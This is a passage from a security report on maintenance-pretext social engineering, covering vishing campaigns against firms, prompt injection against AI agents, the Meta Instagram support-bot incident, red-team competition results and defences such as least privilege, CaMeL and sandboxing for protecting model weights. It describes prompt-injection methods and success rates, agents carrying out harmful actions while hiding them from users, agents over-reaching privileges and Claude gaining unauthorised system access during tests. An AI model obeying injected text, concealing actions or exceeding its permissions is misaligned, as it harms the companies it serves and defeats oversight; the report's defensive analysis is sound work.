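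Two campaigns in 2026 used maintenance pretexts in the strict sense. A data-theft group known as Silent Ransom Group or Luna Moth ran one of them. Between January and May it targeted dozens of American organisations in law, finance and other professional services, according to *Seeking Counsel*, a report by Google's security researchers (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Its callers posed as IT support and claimed to be helping with a data migration or a security problem. They persuaded employees to share their screens or install remote-support software, then searched for sensitive files themselves or had the employee find and send them.

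Login controls do not stop a caller who gets an employee to send the files. Of the callers' methods, this is the one an AI company has most reason to fear from a false request to a storage administrator. Criminals have already used it successfully against law firms.

The FBI's May 2026 alert, *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering*, reports that when a telephone attempt fails, the group sends someone to the victim's premises. The visitor claims to need a copy of the computer's contents or a backup, then copies data to a portable drive. Reams and colleagues investigated similar visits and consider them likely to be the group's work, but they do not formally attribute them to the group because they had little forensic evidence and no extortion demand followed.

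Many of these attacks went from first contact to extortion within one business day, and in some recent cases the attackers began searching for and stealing data in under an hour. Reams and colleagues advise companies to check that every visiting technician has a scheduled work order, and to confirm it directly with the technician's employer or the help desk. They also recommend blocking unapproved remote-support programs and disabling portable drives. Any of these measures could have stopped some of the thefts even if the employee believed the attacker.

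*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes the other campaign, in which a group targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. Its callers, often ringing employees' personal phones, claimed that the company was moving everyone to passkeys or updating its multifactor authentication. A passkey is a login method that works only on the genuine website, so it defeats the fake login pages this group relied on. Employees who thought they were setting one up gave the attackers their login details, and the group then registered its own device on their accounts.

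The story also gave employees an innocent explanation for any security alerts that followed, since people expect alerts when they change their login settings. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* describes another group whose callers told a similar story early in the year. The BlackFile name disappeared in May, but in August Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* that the same operators, or people close to them, were continuing under other names.

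IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) reports that the security company Unit 42 saw these attacks accelerate sharply from around August. Unit 42 also tracks the web addresses that attackers register to imitate particular companies. Among these, healthcare overtook finance in September, and technology firms appeared frequently. The addresses show which companies the attackers meant to target, but not whether the attacks succeeded. Unit 42 adds that attackers sometimes return to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt.

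### What recurs in the attacks

Several of these cases involved outside firms. Cognizant ran Clorox's help desk, and a third party was involved at M&S. The Odido staff who took the calls may have been external call-centre workers, according to anonymous sources cited by Total Telecom. After the loss at Clorox, the company and Cognizant disagreed about whose job it was to prevent it. An AI developer whose cloud provider or contractor can copy its weights needs to agree with that firm beforehand who is responsible for preventing theft.

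The resets show that a login method is only as secure as the procedure for replacing it. A company that issues hardware security keys still has to help employees who lose them, often by telephone and at short notice. If a help-desk worker can register a new key for any caller who sounds convincing, an attacker doesn't need to get past the old one.

The attackers in these cases often used legitimate software. The FBI and CISA list a dozen tools that Scattered Spider misused, most of them made for remote support or remote connections, and caution that the presence of these tools alone does not indicate an attack. An AI company runs copying and backup programs every day, so their use alone would not indicate theft either, and security staff have to check who started a transfer and where the data is going.

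Staff did not reliably follow written rules and warnings during calls. Clorox alleges that Cognizant had a procedure and ignored it, and Odido's staff had received a warning the day before. A rule that a hurried employee can skip offers much less protection than one enforced by software.

The FBI and CISA report that once Scattered Spider has broken into a victim's systems, it looks for backups, source code and documents about stored credentials. Its members also read internal messages to find out whether anyone has noticed them, and they often join the calls in which the victim's staff plan their response. An AI developer that suspects an intrusion therefore needs a way to discuss it outside its ordinary systems.

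### From customer records to model weights

Technical expertise has not protected companies from these calls. Whittaker lists the network equipment maker Cisco and the phone company RingCentral among the victims of attacks like the one on Google. Markovic (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* that an employee of the security company ReliaQuest gave up a password in August 2026. The attackers claim they got further, which ReliaQuest disputes. An AI company's staff would probably not be immune either, though none of these cases is known to have involved model weights.

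Weights are much larger than most of what these groups steal. Reams and colleagues report that attackers took 1.7 gigabytes and then another 14.4 in one theft. One terabyte of weights would be about 60 times as large as both together. To copy it in the hour that Odido needed to block the account, a thief would have to sustain about 2.2 gigabits per second. Few office laptops could send data out that fast, so the size of the weights is good protection when a caller deceives an office worker. It is poor protection when the caller deceives a storage administrator, because the servers that store weights are built to move data even faster.

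Some criminals may already move data on that scale. The BlackFile group downloaded more than a million files from one victim, and it claimed in its ransom notes to have stolen terabytes. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and Larsen and colleagues do not confirm the volumes.

The thieves' motives also affect which cases become public. Most of these groups wanted a ransom, so they told their victims what they had taken, which is how Odido learned of its loss. Some victims still do not report attacks. Norman told MPs he had been advised that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. A state or competitor that obtained model weights through a false migration request would have no reason to announce it.

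## How AI agents respond to false maintenance requests

Some companies now give help-desk and system administration work to AI agents, and attackers have started sending these agents the same kinds of false request they send to staff. In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool. No agent is known to have handed over model weights, so the evidence comes from that incident and from tests in which people tried to mislead agents, often for prize money.

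### How an agent receives its instructions

An AI agent's developer writes standing instructions, which may cover its purpose, limits and tools. A user then sets a task. As the agent works, it reads files, tickets, emails, web pages and the output of its tools. Software joins all this text into one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to produce its next step, which may be an answer or a command to run.

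The software that runs an AI agent labels each part of the model's input, so the model can treat a developer's instruction differently from a sentence in an email. The labels record how text arrived, but they don't prove who wrote it. A ticket from a storage engineer looks the same as one from an intruder using that engineer's account. Other software can check a login or a digital signature, but the model has only the text and whatever the software adds to it.

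Models also have trouble separating instructions from information. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with fixed rules that separate commands from data, but a language model has no such clean separation because it receives both as text.

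Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Researchers call it direct when the attacker talks to the agent as its user, and indirect when the attacker places text where the agent will read it during another task.

### How developers train models to rank sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the document as a "chain of command" for settling conflicts between instructions. Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should prioritise those with higher authority. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 order, from highest to lowest, was OpenAI's own rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, default guidelines and untrusted text.

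The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec also ranked text from files and tools lowest. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes a default rule that models must treat instructions in attachments, tool outputs and quoted text as information. Under this rule, a model may tell its user that an email contains a request for a copy of a database, but it should not make the copy just because of that request.

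Anthropic sets out a similar ranking in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train Claude. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude) and users, and should trust each to a different degree. Anthropic has the highest authority, which gives attackers a reason to impersonate it. Claude is therefore meant to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should also check consequential approvals against other available information, especially for irrevocable actions, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

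Those last two rules fit false maintenance requests well, since such requests often rely on urgency and can lead to an irreversible loss. But the rules describe what Anthropic wants from training, and Anthropic says that training models is difficult.

Ranking sources helps most when a request comes from somewhere that should have no authority, such as a web page, and less when it comes through a channel the company uses to assign work. If a developer tells a storage agent to work through a queue of tickets, an attacker who can file a ticket can give the agent tasks that carry the developer's authority. The agent can follow the ranking correctly and still carry out a task that nobody at the company approved.

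### The Meta support case

In March 2026, Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the tool could reset passwords and perform other account maintenance. It was meant to address slow account recovery. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog that said owners of locked accounts could spend weeks dealing with an automated ticketing system.

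Attackers asked the tool to restore access to other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta explains that its system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on file. Because of a bug, the system sent password reset links to the attackers' addresses. Whoever received a link could take over the account unless its owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

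The takeovers began around 17 April, according to a filing in Maine described in Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). They became widely known at the end of May, when hackers shared the method on Telegram. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* lists the dormant Obama White House account, the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official among the victims. Some attackers took short account names to resell, and Krebs on Security reports that these were allegedly worth more than half a million dollars.

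Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, switched off the tool that day and cancelled the outstanding reset links. Attacks reportedly continued after the company had announced a fix (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). Meta then put every potentially affected account through a mandatory security check.

*Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports from the Maine filing that Meta counted 20,225 affected accounts, an average of about 460 a day over more than six weeks. The true number may be somewhat lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 accounts in that state an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The same is presumably true of the total.

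Observers disagree about what went wrong. Experts told Reuters that the attackers had used prompt injection to get the chatbot to reset accounts without verifying anyone's identity. Krebs on Security reports that Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, thinks AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and can be tricked in the same way. If they are right, Meta's main problem was that the model was too easy to trick.

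Meta blames the software around the model, saying that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the address check was missing from a separate part of the code. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* calls the flaw a "confused deputy", meaning a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on their behalf. The Decoder argues the system should have required confirmation from the original email address or a device Meta had already verified.

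Meta has an interest in blaming a bug, but the evidence mostly supports its explanation. The attackers reportedly made a plain request, so there is little sign that they had to persuade the model. A working address check would have stopped them whatever they said. The hackers who published the method said that two-factor authentication, another control outside the model, blocked it. Meta's planned repair is also to the address check.

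A more suspicious model might still have prevented some takeovers, for example by asking why the address was new. But a human support worker using the same faulty system could have made the same mistake, and Clorox alleges that its help desk made a similar one.

This case involved account recovery, and the attackers did not obtain model weights. It is still relevant to weight theft because the attackers asked for routine maintenance and the system relied on a detail they had supplied. A backup agent would have the same weakness if it sent a copy wherever the requester specified.

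### The public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with prizes in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times against 22 models, or in about 3.4% of attempts.

Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones, at 27.1% against 5.7%. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These figures use the paper's own measure, which must have a narrower base than all attempts because it gives a higher overall success rate, 12.7%. Participants may have faced easier scenarios when they attacked indirectly, so the source of the text might not explain the whole difference. Even so, the agents were clearly bad at ignoring instructions in material they should have treated as information.

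When the organisers repeated a selection of attacks from the competition, the success rate rose sharply, reaching nearly 100% for most models within ten tries. The attacks also worked on models that were not in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that dealt only with indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, coding agents that could run commands, and agents that operated a computer through its screen. In each, the agent was partway through an ordinary task when it read text that the attacker controlled.

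An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

These rates understate the risk to weights because they count only attempts in which the agent also hid the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions for the final reply. An honest reply would help only if somebody read it while the transfer was still running, because after that the thief has a complete copy of the weights.

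Other features of the competition made the attacks easier than they would usually be in practice. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. A determined attacker could plausibly know this much, though. Groups such as Scattered Spider read their victims' internal messages, and an insider may know an agent's routine very well. Participants were also limited to one message per attempt, whereas a real attacker might be able to answer the agent's questions.

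Success rates varied widely between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or more than 300 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios and never in the other 24. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least once in all 37. An attacker who wants one company's weights needs to succeed in only one scenario, so the overall average is a poor guide to their chance of success. It matters more whether that company's agent eventually complies after repeated attempts.

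### Commands and ordinary-looking requests

Some prompt injections imitate the technical form of an instruction so that the model gives them more authority than they deserve. Most people would find such text strange. Other attacks use ordinary social engineering, such as a plausible reason, a claim of authority, a promise or a threat, and could in principle work on a person too.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which imitated technical text, worked in 4.3% of attempts. The next two, which the researchers class as social engineering, worked in 4.1% and 4.0%. The rate for all attempts was 3.2%. Attempts combined about four strategies on average, so these figures don't show the separate effect of each one. But they suggest that a filter that looks only for text resembling a command would miss many successful attacks.

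A good maintenance pretext is subtler than the social engineering in the competition, which relied largely on open pressure. An agent may be able to recognise a threat as suspicious, but a calm request to copy a storage volume before a scheduled migration is not suspicious in itself. The agent could detect the deception only by checking whether anyone had really scheduled the migration.

The competition did include one feature of a good pretext, in that every harmful action was related to the agent's existing task, much as a false migration request is related to a storage agent's normal work. Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the two were related, so their study did not measure how much a close fit helps the attacker. It seems to matter a great deal when the target is a person, given the range of click rates in the phishing experiments.

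No public test appears to measure how often agents comply with false maintenance requests that target model weights. The closest are probably the coding scenarios in the 2026 competition, some of which used copies of real software for training language models. But the published success rates cover many different harmful actions, and none is specifically for copying weights. AI companies may have run such tests privately.

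### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in the 2026 competition and are generally harder to mislead. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older one.

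Greater ability does not by itself make a model more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all the models, the researchers found only a weak link between ability and resistance that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the developer's training methods matter more.

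Most models in the competition also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead. Kimi K2 was the only model tested both ways, and 30% of the reused attacks worked on it with reasoning, compared with 35% without.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that success rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat describes the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

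If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 99% within 25 attempts. The much lower figure after 200 attempts means that some test cases were far harder to attack than others, as in the 2026 competition. The safeguards helped, but an attacker who could keep trying still succeeded more than half the time.

Later cards mostly report progress, although outside readers have disputed one of them. In its June card, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2026 competition. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had played this down beneath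 a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Both descriptions can be correct, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. A company choosing an agent for maintenance work should therefore look for results from many attempts in a setting similar to its own, because a single headline figure can hide a weakness that matters for its work.

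*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that the next version of Fable resisted indirect attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Agents compared with staff

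Staff clicked on roughly one in ten simulated phishing messages, a higher failure rate than any model had in the 2026 competition. This does not show that agents are safer, because the tests were different. Most staff received generic messages, and a click counted as a failure. The agents faced people who were competing for $40,000 in prizes and knew exactly what the agent was doing, and an agent failed only if it completed a harmful action and hid it.

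Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas human administrators differ in experience and habits, so a story that fools one may not fool the next. Different models also share many weaknesses. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, and one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. However, a developer who finds such a weakness can retrain the model and replace every copy.

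An agent does not always respond to the same request in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. An agent that refuses a false request once may therefore accept an identical one later, and a company that tests an agent only once can easily misjudge it.

Attackers can improve their chances by trying many times. Participants in the 2026 competition made an average of 585 attempts each, and further attempts kept producing successes at a roughly constant rate. A help desk would almost certainly notice 585 calls from one person, but an agent can receive that many requests without anyone noticing unless its operator logs refused requests and somebody reviews the log.

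Employees also remember suspicious calls and warn each other. Many agents start each task with no record of earlier ones, so they cannot recognise a new version of a false request they have already received. Software can supply that record, for example by showing the agent recent refusals or by blocking a sender after several of them. Remembering earlier attempts does not guarantee that the next one will fail, as the second call to Odido showed.

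Agents' speed makes their mistakes more damaging. An administrator who starts copying a large amount of data may mention it to a colleague or have second thoughts while the copy runs. An agent can move on to its next task at once, and many instances of it can work in parallel. Meta's tool kept making the same mistake for more than six weeks before the company switched it off. How much damage an agent can do in that time depends on its permissions.

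One advantage of agents is that training can change their behaviour much more than it changes people's. Phishing training at the hospital made far less difference than the step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. An agent also does not get tired or worry about annoying a senior colleague, so it can ask for confirmation as readily at 3 a.m. as at noon.

A company that wants its maintenance done cannot use an agent that refuses every unusual request. In Anthropic's tests of agents without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

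## Limiting what an AI agent can do

An agent that is helpful enough for maintenance work will sometimes act on a false request. Its operator can prepare for this by limiting what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds whatever the worker believes. To protect model weights, an AI company needs similar controls that hold even when the agent is convinced it should copy the weights.

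OpenAI takes this approach because recognising an attack can be as hard as recognising a lie. Defences that only try to detect malicious text have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026).

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, what it can ask each tool to do, how much data comes back and how much authority it can pass to another agent. For a storage agent, the details of each request matter most. General permission to use a copying tool could let the agent copy any checkpoint to any destination, whereas permission to copy one checkpoint to one company system is of little use to a thief who wants the file somewhere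 else.

Companies rarely set employees' access task by task, because nobody has time to do it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Software can work out the permissions when it assigns a task, then issue a short-lived credential. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But if the software works out the permissions from a false ticket, it will grant whatever the attacker asked for, so it also needs a source of information that the requester cannot edit.

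An agent can do its work without holding credentials. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that keeps passwords and keys out of the software container where the model runs. The agent requests an operation, and a separate program uses the key to perform it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar arrangement for its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's environment, and the agent gets a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's access.

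Least privilege is difficult to apply to infrastructure work because an agent repairing a failed system can't always know in advance what access it will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) accepts that useful agents need authority that can change during a task. But agents often choose more than they need. In a 544-scenario test cited in the paper, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Anthropic saw similar behaviour when Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

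A developer can avoid much of this conflict by separating the weights from other infrastructure work. If a separate transfer service does the copying, an agent can restart servers, replace failed machines and schedule backups without being able to read a weight file. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but does not give the number. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, which would exclude copying frontier weights.

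*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve access for someone else, or influence another agent that has access. Agents that do administrative work may well manage accounts, so a company reviewing their permissions should treat the right to grant access to the weights the same as access to the weights.

### Checks made by ordinary software

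Ordinary software can check each action an agent proposes against fixed rules before the action runs. For example, a rule may allow weights to be copied only to destinations on an approved list. The software applies the rule the same way every time, so making the request more persuasive or repeating it doesn't help the attacker. A working check of this kind would have prevented the Instagram takeovers.

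Someone still has to write the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this as an unsolved problem for agents in general, because existing systems can enforce a policy but do not supply one. A general assistant may have thousands of legitimate reasons to send a file somewhere. Rules for model weights should be easier to write, since a company keeps the weights in few places that seldom change. Rules that are too strict will still block genuine work, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

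### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Some designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. One is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It uses these to write a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to use, in what order and under what conditions. The planning model never receives what the tools return. When the program needs information from an email or document, a separate reading model, which has no tools, extracts it and returns a value, such as a date or a file name.

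CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and stores the values where the planning model can't see them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules. It can refuse, for instance, to email private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. *CaMeLoT* also presents a successor to CaMeL that adds checks on the plan before it runs.

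This design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. If the program only checks the free space on a storage system, a false instruction in a file cannot make the agent also copy a checkpoint. The text can still change a value, such as the name of a destination, or affect which planned branch the program follows. The labels and rules are meant to prevent this.

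The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. The researchers had switched off the rules about data, so these figures measure the effect of separation alone. Adding rules would prevent more attacks but could block some legitimate work.

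Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in the program. In several cases, an agent could not find data for the exact equipment or dates requested, so it returned data for something similar, and the program continued anyway. A storage agent with this fault might copy the wrong checkpoint, so its program should compare each result with the original request.

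Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent may correctly treat a piece of text as data but then include it in an instruction to the next agent, which trusts it. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps anything a tool returned out of the instructions. In tests with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

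GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A better reason for confidence in CaMeL is that its design rules out a whole class of attacks. However, the current interpreter can miss some indirect links between values, so it may not always enforce the separation.

CaMeL reduces performance more in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it for such agents and tested it on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version completed 28% of them at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Its planning model had to plan in advance for every window and message that might appear. The reduction would probably be smaller for a storage agent that uses commands with predictable results.

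Other designs from 2026 try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks an action. It scored between 64% and 91% for usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs. *SPIDES* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against five models operating a web browser, and that its defence required human approval less often than earlier defences with the same guarantees. However, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that better system design can recover only part of the usefulness lost to such controls.

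Ticket queues are difficult to handle in all designs of this type. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the company treats each ticket as a request, a false ticket goes straight to the planning model. If the company treats the ticket as untrusted text, the planning model has no description of the job to work from. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when users tell an agent to do whatever a text says than when they name the action themselves. A company can therefore define a few maintenance jobs in advance and let a ticket supply only the details, such as the name of a checkpoint. Software can check those details before the job runs.

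### Confirmation by a person

Human confirmation makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending weights outside the company. In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies published guidance on AI agents that, according to CyberScoop, calls for a person to approve high-impact actions. Under the guidance, the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

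In practice, people approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a sign of what security researchers call approval fatigue. An automated check by another model blocked 89% of the same commands.

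Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own employer's weights may be more careful. But they may not stay careful through dozens of prompts a day.

Prompts often fail because they tell people too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

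A company can reduce fatigue by asking for confirmation rarely and providing more information when it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and require extra confirmation if it can't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Someone asked to approve copying a checkpoint needs to see who planned the migration and whether the destination matches the plan.

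People may also judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they probably reject many of the plans over quality rather than safety. Even with the automated check in place, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

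### Isolated environments

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files and network connections an agent can use. The agent can work freely inside it, so it needs to ask for permission less often. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. In an internal phishing exercise at the company, Claude sent out a deceived employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have prevented the loss.

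Restricting an agent to approved network addresses may not be enough. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that Claude Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service, because the sandbox allowed all traffic to that service. Anthropic fixed this by checking that each request carried the session's own token. A developer that stores weights with a cloud provider needs a similar safeguard, because a rule that allows traffic to the provider's storage service may not distinguish the developer's account from another customer's.

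A sandbox also fails if somebody sets it up wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because a third party's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of that environment when it needed several layers of defence. On its own computing clusters, the company now blocks all outbound traffic by default and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

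### Logs that the agent cannot alter

A log is reliable evidence only if the agent can't change it. Software outside the agent's environment should write the log and store it where the agent's credentials don't allow it to edit or delete entries. Each agent also needs its own identity, so that investigators can tell which one acted. The Agyn platform gives each agent a digital certificate when the agent starts, and passes the agent's identity along with each request.

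Even an accurate log can make a theft look normal. Anthropic warns that after malicious text has misled an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. A more useful log would also record which ticket led to the action, where each detail came from and which checks it passed.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder. The virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. ASD's advice of July 2026 mentions live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent, which together could stop a transfer of weights before it finishes.

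### Example: a ticket to copy a checkpoint

Suppose an AI company's infrastructure agent receives a ticket asking it to copy a checkpoint to new storage. The company already has a fixed procedure for this job, and the agent has no standing access to the weights.

A model without tools reads the ticket and extracts the checkpoint's name, the destination and the migration's reference number. Ordinary software looks these up in the company's register of approved storage and its migration schedule, which neither the agent nor the person who filed the ticket can edit. If the details match, the person responsible for the checkpoint sees the records and decides whether to confirm. A separate service receives a short-lived credential and makes the copy only after that person confirms.

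| Check | If the ticket is false | If the ticket is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Is the destination approved for weights? | Stop if it is not in the register | Continue, because the storage team registered it at installation |
| Does the schedule list this checkpoint and destination? | Escalate to the person responsible if there is no match | Continue, because the details match |
| Does the person responsible confirm the migration? | Stop, because that person knows of no such plan | Continue after confirmation |
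| Does the credential fit the approved copy? | Issue no credential | Issue one for this checkpoint and destination, with an early expiry |
| Does the transfer follow the plan? | Log the refused request and alert the security team | Log the copy, and halt it if it departs from the plan |

The software should reject any request to send weights to an unapproved destination, because the company has no reason to send them there. If the work is missing from the schedule, the software should escalate the request, since a genuine engineer may have forgotten to add it. It should find the right person to contact in the company's own records and ignore any contact details in the ticket.

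This procedure will sometimes delay genuine work. If the storage team has installed a new system but not registered it, the agent must wait until the team does so through the normal process, even if the migration is urgent. If the agent could make exceptions for urgent work, an attacker could get around the check by claiming urgency.

The checks work even if the ticket comes from a real engineer's stolen account, because they do not depend on who filed it. They are much weaker against an insider who can edit both the register and the schedule, who could then make the records match a false request. The colleague asked to confirm the request might see nothing wrong. To catch this, the company needs a second approver who verifies the migration independently of those records.

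## Checking a maintenance request and requiring a second approver

Maintenance requests also reach people directly, by telephone, in a chat message or from a technician at the door. Before anyone acts on a request that involves model weights, the company needs to confirm who is asking, check that it planned the work and have a second person approve the request. Somebody should watch the work, and the company should withdraw the access it granted when the work is finished.

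### Confirming who is asking

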